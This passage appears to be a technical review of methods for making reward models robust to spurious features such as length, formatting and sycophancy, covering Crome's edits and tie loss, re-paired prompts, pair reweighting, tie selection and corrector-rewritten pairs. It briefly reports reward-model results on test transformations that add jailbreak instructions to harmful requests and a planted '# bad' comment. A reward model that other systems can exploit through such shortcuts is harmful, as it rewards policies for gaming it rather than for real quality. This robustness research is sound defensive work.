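Suppose that a response has k quality attributes and ℓ spurious features, each equal to +1 or −1. The theorem assumes that:

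- the true reward depends only on the quality attributes and on products of two of them, and few of these terms matter;
- the learned reward can also use the spurious features, as well as products that involve them;
- each edit flips one quality attribute and leaves the others as they were;
- spurious features do not change when a quality attribute changes;
- the learner sees the exact difference in true reward for each of m edited pairs and, among all the weights that fit, picks those with the smallest total absolute size.

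Under these conditions the error in the learned weights is at most

4√2 × R × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m))

where R is the total absolute size of the true weights, leaving out a small number of the largest. The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm, so in principle a reward model could face thousands of them and still learn the right weights from a moderate number of edits.

In the central step of the proof, edits that don't change length produce pairs in which both responses are equally long. Length then contributes nothing to any observed difference in reward, so the rule that prefers small weights sets the weight on length to zero.

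That zero comes from the fitting rule, not the pairs. Crome also trains on the original preferences, which can teach a reward model to favor longer responses. Perfect edits would leave that bias in place, as in the two-weight example.

The assumption that spurious features stay fixed causes more trouble. Suppose every edit that lowers completeness also shortens the response by an equal amount. Only the sum of the weights on completeness and length then affects the fit. A weight of 1 on completeness and 0 on length fits perfectly, but so does the reverse. Preferring small weights doesn't resolve this, since both solutions have the same total size, and more pairs of this kind would not help.

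The empty table shows that this happens, and the paper's description of its edits is consistent with this. A diagram in both versions includes a group of spurious features that change along with the attribute being edited. The first version acknowledges that its assumptions are idealised and that imperfect edits can introduce noise. Noise would average out over many pairs, but an editor that shortens a response whenever it makes it less complete adds a consistent false signal.

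Even if all the assumptions held, the bound would be too loose to apply to Crome. The proof excludes fewer than k/80 of the weights from R, so recovering even one weight exactly requires more than 80 attributes. With five attributes, R is the total size of all the true weights, and the bound allows an error of at least 4.5 times R, while setting every weight to zero would give an error of at most R. In practice, the learner also gets only a label for which response is better, not the exact difference in reward.

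### Tie pairs and the tie loss

Crome uses a second kind of training pair to handle features that change along with quality. It takes two responses to the same prompt, attaches them to an unrelated prompt, and labels them equally good. In one example, two summaries of the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a programmer's question about two standards for sending data through cables. One summary describes the play better, but both are useless to the programmer, so neither should score higher. If one is longer, the pair teaches the reward model not to give it credit for length.

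No further editing is needed, which avoids the risk of another imperfect rewrite. The two responses can come from the original data or from an edited pair. The completeness edit is a good source because the tied responses then have the same difference in length that the edit introduced by mistake.

Let d be the score of one response minus the score of the other, and σ the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss for a tie pair is

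tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is the average of two Bradley–Terry losses, one for each possible winner. Multiplying out σ(d) × σ(−d) gives 1 / (2 + e^d + e^(−d)), so the tie loss can also be written as

½ log(2 + e^d + e^(−d))

The tie loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, because e^d + e^(−d) has its smallest value, 2, at d = 0. The minimum loss is ½ log 4, or 0.69, and the loss rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2 in either direction. The slope, σ(d) − ½, has the same sign as d, so gradient descent always moves the scores closer together. The slope's magnitude never exceeds one half, which limits how much any single tie pair can affect the scores.

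The total loss should be the preference loss plus λ times the tie loss, where λ sets the weight of the ties and equals 1 in the experiments. Equation 2 in both versions of the paper instead subtracts the tie term, which already begins with a minus sign. Taken literally, the equation rewards unequal scores instead of penalizing them. As the score difference d grows, the printed term approaches −|d|/2 and has no lower limit, so training would drive the scores of two equally irrelevant responses further apart.

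The minus sign in the equation is almost certainly a misprint. The paper's stated aim is to bring d close to zero, and reward models trained with the wrong sign would be unlikely to produce the reported results. Anyone implementing the method from the equation should change the sign to a plus.

The filter works differently for ties, because the target probability that one response is better than the other is one half. Crome keeps a tie pair only if the baseline's probability is below 0.3 or above 0.7, which means the baseline clearly favors one irrelevant response over the other.

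In the two-weight example, one step on the tie made from the completeness edit changes the length weight by −0.09, which reverses a little over half of the +0.15 that the faulty edit added. The tie doesn't change the quality weight, because both responses have zero quality as answers to the unrelated prompt.

Unlike the two-weight model, a large neural network can learn to ignore length and formatting when a response is off-topic and still reward them when it is on-topic. The published paper comes close to describing this outcome when it explains that ties teach a model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant". A model that had learned this would treat every unrelated-prompt tie correctly but still have a formatting bias on on-topic responses, where the bias matters.

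### Results by base model

The Crome experiments trained two types of reward model from each of three open language models. One is the Bradley–Terry type. The other is a pairwise type that reads both responses together and predicts which is better, so it can't score a single response. The table compares models trained only on UltraFeedback, with RRM (a method that re-pairs responses with other prompts), and with Crome. Each cell gives accuracy in that order, and the last column gives Crome's lead over RRM in percentage points.

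| Type and base model | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard subset | Lead on reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 | 58.9 / 69.2 / 65.8 | +4.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 / 78.2 / 80.8 | 46.3 / 59.7 / 58.7 | +8.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 / 67.0 / 72.5 | 38.3 / 49.3 / 53.6 | +5.4 |
| Pairwise, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 81.2 / 82.5 / 87.8 | 63.6 / 71.1 / 72.3 | +8.0 |
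| Pairwise, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2 / 82.0 / 83.2 | 52.9 / 64.8 / 61.7 | +3.0 |
| Pairwise, Gemma-2-2B | 53.8 / 66.2 / 70.7 | 33.3 / 43.8 / 50.0 | +5.0 |

Crome has the best RewardBench average in every row. The paper's headline gain of 5.3 points over RRM comes from a pairwise model, but the Bradley–Terry model built on the same base gained 2.0 points.

Crome scores 1.0 to 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard in three of the six rows. Its advantage comes mainly from safety, where it leads by 6 to 12 points in every row, and reasoning, where it leads by 1 to 10.

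The averages on reWordBench, the test of rewording, also combine very different results. Its makers had not released the test, so the researchers rebuilt it with 23 transformations. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B-IT model's accuracy improved over RRM by 28 to 51 points on three transformations that add a jailbreak instruction to a harmful request, by 24.5 points when the answer formats in mathematics were swapped, and by 5.6 points on paraphrasing. Its accuracy fell by 31.1 points when each code snippet in a pair had the other appended to it. The Bradley–Terry model on the same base lost 18.9 points when the code carried the comment "# bad".

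RewardBench 2 separates the content errors more clearly. Crome scored 65.3% on factuality, compared with 58.7% for the model trained only on UltraFeedback and 55.8% for RRM. It scored 31.9% on precise instructions and 61.8% on mathematics, both about two points below the UltraFeedback-only model. Those two-point differences amount to only a few cases, but there is no sign that the edits helped in either category. A language model can easily insert a false claim into a paragraph, but it may be harder for it to break one exact constraint, or one step of a calculation, while leaving the rest intact.

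The evidence on length is encouraging but one-sided. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports accuracy on 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome ranked 83.1% of them correctly, RRM 68.6% and the ordinary model 65.3%. Some of this gain may come from safety prompts, where the right answer is often a brief refusal. The test also has no matching pairs in which the correct response is longer, so it could not detect a reward model that had begun to penalise length.

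RRM's RewardBench average stayed at about 82.5% when it received 50% more examples of the same kind, so the gap with Crome remained. Replacing UltraFeedback with better data, 20,000 prompts from Skywork's preference collection, narrowed Crome's lead to 1.9 points on reWordBench and 1.2 on RewardBench's safety subset. The ordinary model trained on Skywork data already scored 88.7% on safety, so the edits had less room to improve it.

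The researchers also used the pairwise models for best-of-N sampling on harmful prompts. With two samples, the selected response complied with the harmful request 32.2% of the time under Crome and 32.8% under the ordinary model. With 32 samples, the figures were 39.4% and 42.1%. Compliance rose with more samples under both models, but it rose less under Crome.

### Edits with and without ties

The researchers tested what the ties contribute by training pairwise Gemma-2-9B-IT models on the edits alone and on the edits with several kinds of tie. Besides the unrelated-prompt ties, they tried paraphrases of the same response and content-matched ties, in which a language model rewrites the worse response in its original style to match the content of the better one. The table shows each model's lead over RRM in percentage points.

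| Added pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard subset | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edits and unrelated-prompt ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Edits and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Edits and content-matched ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Edits with both unrelated-prompt and content-matched ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Adding unrelated-prompt ties to the edits raises the RewardBench score, and nearly all of the gain comes from Chat-Hard. Safety and reasoning hardly change. The paper's figures don't support its claim that adding any kind of tie beats using the edits alone. Paraphrase and content-matched ties slightly lower the RewardBench average, and unrelated-prompt ties reduce the lead on reWordBench by about a point.

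This pattern fits the suspicion that a network can learn to ignore style only when a response is off-topic. Unrelated-prompt ties help most on Chat-Hard, where many of the bad responses are polished answers to something the user didn't ask. Content-matched ties, which compare styles under the prompt the responses were written for, help most when the test changes the wording. Unrelated-prompt ties seem to help with responses that don't fit the prompt, while content-matched ties seem to reduce sensitivity to wording.

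The choice of attributes also matters. RewardBench accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers edited responses along five usually spurious features (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) instead of the attributes Gemini listed.

The choice of editor also affects the results. When Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller open model, replaced Gemini as the editor, Crome's RewardBench average fell from 87.8% to 85.2% and its reWordBench average from 73.1% to 67.9%. Both averages were still above RRM's, but on Chat-Hard Crome scored 68.8% against RRM's 72.0%.

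Reward models trained on the edits were better at choosing between responses than the editors were. Gemini chose correctly 85.0% of the time when asked directly to compare the responses in RewardBench, about three points less than the reward model trained on its edits. Making a known change to a response is easier than judging two unfamiliar ones, because the change determines which version is worse. That advantage doesn't extend to errors the editor can't detect, such as the claim about sunlight and cleared forests, which it left in the response labelled accurate.

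## Teaching the model to ignore style: reversed labels, ties and re-paired prompts

Crome edits the substance of a response and tries to leave its style alone. A developer can also do the opposite, for example by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing or by breaking a paragraph into bullet points. Style edits are harder to label because adding bullet points may make an answer better, worse or neither, while inserting a false claim makes it worse.

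Developers have labeled such pairs in two ways. A reversed label marks the styled version as worse, to counteract a model's tendency to score it too high. A tie marks the two versions as equally good.

### What each label does to the scores

Let s be the styled version's score minus the plain version's, and let h be the probability that the label assigns to the styled version being better. The training loss is

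loss = −[h log σ(s) + (1 − h) log σ(−s)]

A reversed label sets h to 0, which leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the plain version as the chosen response. A tie sets h to ½, which gives the tie loss that Crome uses.

The slope of this loss is σ(s) − h, so training stops changing the scores once σ(s) equals h. With a tie, it stops when the two scores are equal. With a reversed label it never stops, because σ(s) is always above zero, so each step lowers the styled version's score a little more.

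In the two-weight example, a padded correct answer initially scores one point higher than a plain correct one. One step on a tie lowers the length weight from 1.0 to 0.77, and further steps bring it closer to zero without crossing it. One step with a reversed label lowers the weight to 0.27, and a second step takes it to −0.30, so the model penalises length. In a real training run, the ordinary pairs push the weight back up, and its final value depends on how many reversed pairs the developer adds.

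Both labels can be wrong. If a third of readers prefer the padded version, the label h should be one third, and the best score difference is log(h / (1 − h)), or about −0.7. A developer therefore needs to know what share of readers prefer each version before choosing a label.

### Five biases measured against people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected this information for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Their jargon example changes a plain remark that exercise helps with blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

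The researchers tested 100 pairs for each feature. GPT-4o wrote both versions of each answer, following RATE's two-rewrite procedure. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about language-processing research and needed expertise.

The study uses two measures:

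- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature. The target is people's own skew, which may be far from 50%.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The target is zero.

A model can do well on skew and badly on miscalibration. If people prefer the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model scores it higher only in the other 50, the skews match but the miscalibration is 100%.

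Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the average skews for four of the features and the score difference s that would match people's choices.

| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Score difference that matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat lower | 0 |
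| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −0.7 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −1.3 |

The models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Across all five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4%, and the models' skew differed from people's by an average of 20.5 points.

A reversed label would match people's choices on about four in five jargon pairs but only one in ten structure pairs. For sycophancy, a tie matches people's choices on average, but it may still be the wrong label because people may like flattery that does them no good. A developer who wants less flattery than users would choose has a reason to reverse the label, though the resulting model would be miscalibrated by this study's measure.

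The judges disagreed most about length. The published agreement rates imply that all three agreed on only about one length pair in six, compared with more than half of the vagueness pairs. When readers disagree this much, a tie or an intermediate value of h describes their views better than a firm label.

Using a language model to label the pairs would not solve the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time.

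### What the models had already learned from

All four reward models had been trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference collection. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Most of these choices were probably not made by humans, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels for about 73% of the original collection. The four models may therefore have learned some of their bias from ArmoRM's labels.

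The collection also includes OffsetBias, whose wrong but attractive responses were meant to counter biases such as length. It supplied 8,504 of the original 81,973 pairs, about one in ten. Models trained on this mixture still chose the longer version nearly twice as often as people did, so this proportion of OffsetBias pairs did not remove the length bias. The pairs may have reduced it, but there was no matched model trained without them for comparison.

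One likely reason is that the rejected responses in OffsetBias also contain errors or miss the point, so a reward model can learn to detect those faults without learning anything about padding in an otherwise sound answer. OffsetBias also overlaps little with the five features. Its test directly covers only one of them, length, and another of its categories, a bias toward specific details, is close to the opposite of vagueness.

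### Repairing the biases with reversed labels

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork pairs in which neither response had the target feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the chosen one. They then fine-tuned the existing models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and for jargon, they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, a collection of user conversations.

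Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average skew gap fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The results vary widely by feature, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
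| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved, and they account for the whole of the average gain. (The intervals treat the scores before and after training as separate samples, although the test pairs were the same, so they are probably wider than necessary.)

On length, the models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. Reversed labels lower the scores of long answers in general, including the ones that people liked.

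Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that training overcorrected for structure and sycophancy. The models had favoured lists about as often as people did, but after training they were about ten points below people. They had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and training widened that gap. The diagnosis therefore gave reason not to correct for either feature.

A combined repair left out those two features and used 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. It lowered the skew to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, so one model kept most of the benefit of three separate repairs.

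The pairs are less clean than the test pairs because the rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o added the feature, so the two responses differ in quality as well as style. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected response, which risks the same kind of editor artefact as in OffsetBias.

He and colleagues used the same recipe for the habits that RewardExplainer found, but an equal amount of ordinary preference data produced most of the gain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has no comparison with an equal amount of ordinary data. Overcorrection is also hard to rule out from results like these. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to distinguish a successful repair from an overcorrection or a shift to another bias.

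### Re-pairing responses with other prompts

Re-pairing places existing responses under different prompts, so unlike these repairs, it doesn't need a list of features or a language model to add them. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, tried an early version. It treated a response to the right prompt as chosen and a random response to another prompt as rejected, even if the chosen response had lost its original comparison. In preliminary experiments, this made the reward model more robust and weakened the link between its scores and length, although the method does not target length.

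*RRM* develops the idea into a full procedure. It shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses to other prompts. Those six responses form 15 possible pairs, labelled by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, keep the original label (one pair).
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins (eight pairs).
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie (six pairs).

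The second rule assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt. This is usually true, since a language model wrote the response for that prompt, but not if the response is harmful or nonsensical.

The method is meant to separate how well a response serves its prompt from artefacts, such as length, that look the same under any prompt. If longer responses are always better in the original data, no amount of that data can show whether length or quality causes the preference. Re-pairing breaks this link. The chosen response was longer about 60% of the time in the original data, but lengths were nearly balanced in the re-paired data.

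From this, *RRM* concludes that a model trained on the expanded data has no causal link from artefact to preference. That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason that limits Crome's unrelated-prompt ties. A model can ignore length when a response is off topic and still choose the longer of two on-topic responses, and a policy in training nearly always produces on-topic responses. The added pairs make length less useful as a general shortcut, so a network may well stop using it, but they don't guarantee that it will.

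Re-pairing can only teach the model to ignore artefacts that are visible without the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase. It cannot address sycophancy, because an answer that echoes a user's opinion no longer does so when paired with a different prompt. It also adds no new comparisons between on-topic answers, so it cannot teach the model when a list is appropriate or help it notice a false claim in an on-topic answer.

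The experiments used about 700,000 preference pairs and a pairwise reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The researchers scored a random half of the added pairs with an ordinary reward model and filtered them as Crome does, which brought the total to 2.4 million. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
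| With re-paired prompts | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The largest gain was on Chat-Hard, which has many off-topic responses, while Reasoning fell by four points. *RRM* suggests that Reasoning fell because artefacts matter less in mathematics and code. Dilution may also have contributed to the drop, since fewer than a third of the training examples still compared two answers to the same prompt.

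The effect on selected responses was larger. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 characters with the ordinary model to 1,770 with the new one. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. Policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) on responses ranked by each model showed a similar gain, from 33.5% to 52.5%.

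The ties contributed little to this. Without them, the DPO policy's adjusted win rate was 51.7% and its responses were just as short. Its overall score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was slightly higher, at 8.44 against 8.31. Most of the effect must therefore have come from the comparisons between on-topic and off-topic responses.

In a further test, the researchers planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. The ordinary reward model then favoured responses that opened with this phrase much more than the re-paired model did. Re-pairing should handle this kind of artefact best, because the phrase looks the same under every prompt.

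### Reweighting pairs instead of adding them

*DynaCF* uses edited responses to test the reward model but never trains on them. Simple rules strip formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen response, and the reward model scores the stripped versions during training. If the margin between the chosen and rejected responses depends heavily on what the rules removed, the original pair gets less weight in training.

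Let m be the original margin and m′ the margin after stripping. Then

sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of stripped versions with m′ below zero)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets an extra penalty for a reversed ranking. The weight multiplies the pair's Bradley–Terry loss.

The ordinary pair from the two-weight example, whose chosen response is both correct and longer, has a margin of 1.5. Removing the extra length reduces the margin to 0.5, so the sensitivity is 1.0 and the pair's weight falls to its floor of 0.1. A training step then raises each of the model's two weights by 0.018 instead of 0.18. The length bias grows more slowly but does not reverse, because the pair still raises both weights equally.

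Any reversal has to come from other pairs already in the data, such as those with a short correct response and a long wrong one. The chosen responses in these pairs have little styling to strip, so the pairs keep close to full weight. *DynaCF* therefore shifts influence towards pairs in which the rejected response has the favoured style, and it can't help if the dataset has none.

This approach doesn't require labeling long or structured responses as worse, which lowers the risk of overcorrection. But the probes may remove useful information, and they leave the rejected response unchanged. Sensitivity is also measured in units of the score, so the same settings will discount more pairs in a model whose scores are more spread out.

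The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy comparisons changed by at most 0.2 points, so the models did not simply learn to prefer plainer answers.

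When the researchers computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, below the ordinary model's. A reward model that has not yet learned any preferences gives no useful indication of which shortcuts it will take.

Fixed weights can still work if they come from a better measurement. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each Skywork pair affects a reward model's errors on chosen benchmarks and reweighted the pairs accordingly. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, with no loss of overall accuracy. The same weights worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. Performance on one safety subset got worse. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. This kind of check is easier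 with reweighting than with synthetic data, because reweighting uses only existing pairs, which researchers can read.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties are easy to produce, so a developer may have far more than training requires. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ones to keep. Their method mainly trains DPO policies rather than reward models. The one neural reward model in their experiments is a small network that takes 20 synthetic numbers as input instead of text. The mathematics also applies to reward models, because a DPO policy implies a score for each response and the loss on a tie has the same form in both cases.

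In their linear theory, a policy learns a spurious feature if the feature predicts the winner directly or correlates with another feature that does. Both patterns come from the data's source, so adding more pairs from that source doesn't help. Ties whose two responses differ only in the spurious feature have neither problem.

The tie loss has the largest effect on ties whose scores differ most, and no effect on ties that the model already scores equally. So the selection rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, score all the candidate ties with it, and keep those with the largest difference in either direction. Moya and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule based on these differences alone does better on average for small changes. Individual ties can still do harm when features are correlated. Crome's filter applies a rougher version of the same rule by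 keeping ties that the baseline model scores unequally.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, while seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size, went with the better hotel in training but with the worse one in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in a safe response, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The small reward model gained about 7.5 points when the same number of ties were selected rather than random.

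Reducing a model's reliance on a feature can lower accuracy where the feature still predicts the label. In the emoji task, adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on data like the training set.

Adding ties to an already trained language model worked less well than training a new one on the ordinary pairs and ties together, which was Moya and colleagues' usual method. When they continued from a model already trained on the ordinary pairs, as a developer patching an existing model would, all 2,000 hotel ties raised test accuracy to only 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a new model. The average squared score difference between tied hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8 in the patched model but fell to 0.5 in the new one. The patched model therefore became more accurate but no less sensitive to the irrelevant details. The small reward model showed almost no such difference in accuracy,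 so it remains unclear whether full-sized reward models share the problem.

All of these experiments rely on edits that are known to leave quality unchanged. Changing a hotel's lobby size meets this condition by construction, but padding an explanation may affect its quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from ordinary text.

### Changing the representation instead of the data

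Other methods leave the preference pairs alone and change what the scoring head can use. Fein and colleagues average a reward model's internal activity over long correct answers and over short ones, then, before scoring, remove the direction that separates the two averages. This reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but it did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of contrasting examples to remove several such directions from the scoring head, and reports better results than fine-tuning across eight reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also edits a finished model, targeting features that a program can count, such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in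 *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, train the model to split its representation in two and compute the score from only one part. After training on data with a planted opening phrase, their model lost 1.7 points of accuracy on test data from the same source, while an ordinary model lost 11.4. Methods that edit a finished model are quick to apply and easy to undo, but removing a direction treats the feature as irrelevant on every prompt, as a tie does on one. Unlike well-chosen pairs, it cannot teach a model that a list suits a recipe but not a condolence letter.

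Both approaches need outside information about which features are spurious. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can separate spurious features from real ones if it has a measured proxy for the spurious feature, such as a word count, or if its labellers differ enough in their biases. If every labeller shares a bias, the model can't distinguish it from a genuine preference using their choices alone.

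## Having a corrector rewrite flawed responses

In correction, a corrector repairs a flawed response that the policy produced. Editing instead starts from a fault that somebody has chosen, such as a false claim or a padded paragraph. The policy may never make that mistake, and it will make others that nobody thought to list.

### The procedure

A developer can build such pairs in five steps:

1. Sample responses from the policy and keep those with a fault, preferably ones that the current reward model scores highly.
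2. Have a critic list the faults and say where each one is.
3. Give the corrector the response and the list, and have it repair those faults and copy everything else.
4. Check that the listed faults have gone, that the rest of the text is the same, and that the repair hasn't introduced a new fault.
5. Label the repaired version as chosen and the original as rejected.

The rejected response then contains a real mistake in the policy's own wording. This matters because a model that detects injected errors can still miss natural-looking ones. On the formal proofs described earlier, for example, the judge model Selene did much worse on mistakes typical of proof-writing models than on small injected changes.

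Real mistakes also appear in the data about as often as the policy makes them. If developers trained the policy against the reward model, many of the policy's remaining mistakes will be ones that the reward model scores too high. Pairs that match these mistakes with their corrections have small or negative margins, so they change the weights most.

Some faults don't suit correction. If a response uses the wrong method from the first line, the corrector has to replace nearly all of it, so the pair no longer isolates a specific difference.

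### From human corrections to CLAIR

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a small language model answered questions using supplied passages. Human annotators marked the errors in each answer and then fixed them with "minimal local edits". This took about six minutes per answer, compared with about 15 minutes to write one from scratch.

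Wu, Hu and colleagues used the corrected answers to judge how complete other answers were. They identified the passage sentences that each corrected answer drew on, sampled four new answers from the policy, and ranked the new answers by how well their source sentences matched those of the corrected answer. Both answers in each training pair came from the policy, so the reward model was not trained on the annotators' wording. A reward model trained on the resulting 6,821 pairs ranked 70.9% of comparisons correctly. Another, trained on 14,981 ordinary human preferences, reached 57.2%, although it had the harder task of predicting which answer people preferred overall.

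*Aligner* (2024) trains a model to be the corrector. The model learns to turn original answers into corrected ones, using a dataset of questions with both versions. A warm-up stage pairs answers with themselves, so the model learns to copy before it learns to edit. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works one sentence at a time, copying a sentence if it is sound and rewriting it if it isn't. Both systems improve another model's answers directly, but a developer could also use one as the corrector in step 3.

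*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned corrections into preference pairs with a method called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, with the revision becoming the chosen response. CLAIR has no separate critique, so the corrector also determines what to change. The paper used the pairs to train policies, not reward models, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

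CLAIR might work simply because GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model than Llama, writes every chosen response. To test this, the researchers built a control set called Stronger Preferred, in which GPT-4-turbo answers each prompt from scratch instead of revising Llama's answer. They also built two sets in which a judge picks the better of two existing answers. The table shows how similar the paired responses are and how much training on each set changed Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. The score changes are in percentage points, averaged over 18 training checkpoints.

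| Pairs | Tokens shared | Edit distance in characters | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 39% | 1,258 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 18% | 1,203 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −6.9 | −2.7 |

Two separate Llama answers share nearly as many tokens as an answer and its CLAIR revision do, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR's lead in similarity as wide. The average edit distance between an answer and its revision is also more than 1,100 characters, which is a lot for a minimal repair.

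The clearest result comes from the control, Stronger Preferred. GPT-4-turbo writes every chosen response in both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, yet training on Stronger Preferred made the policy worse with both losses. Having a stronger model write the chosen responses is therefore not enough, and the smaller differences between the two responses in each CLAIR pair seem to matter.

CLAIR's advantage over the judged Llama answers depends on the training loss. It appeared with APO-zero, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities, and with it the CLAIR pairs did worse than the judged answers on this version of the test and about equally well on a later one. This isn't necessarily a bad sign for reward models, even though DPO's loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model doesn't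 generate text, so it isn't affected by the shifts in probability that APO-zero is meant to control.

### Edits that follow a critique

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* corrects responses under much stricter rules. The researchers tell the editor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, not to answer the question and to make only the changes a critique requests. If the critique identifies a false statement, the editor may replace that one piece of information. It must leave all other errors alone, and it must not improve the style or add anything. Before it responds, it must recheck each change against the critique.

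The researchers used this prompt to compare critics, not to make training pairs. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each problem, and a reward model selected the top two. Two other reward models then wrote critiques of these answers, and Gemini used the critiques to edit them. Training had rewarded one critic only for picking the right response, and the other also for making the same points as human critics.

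Edits based on the second critic's comments solved 68.4% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, and 87.2% of those in HumanEval+, a programming test. Edits based on the first critic's comments solved 67.0% and 82.3%. The editor and the selected answers were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the critiques.

Although the paper doesn't discuss it, a strict editor suits reward modelling because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so an error left in both responses does little harm. The developer also knows which fault the pair is about. Someone training a policy to imitate the chosen response would instead want that response to be as good as possible. To make such pairs, a developer would give the editor one response at a time. The published prompt supplies two, which lets the editor mix them.

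### Reward models from experts' edits

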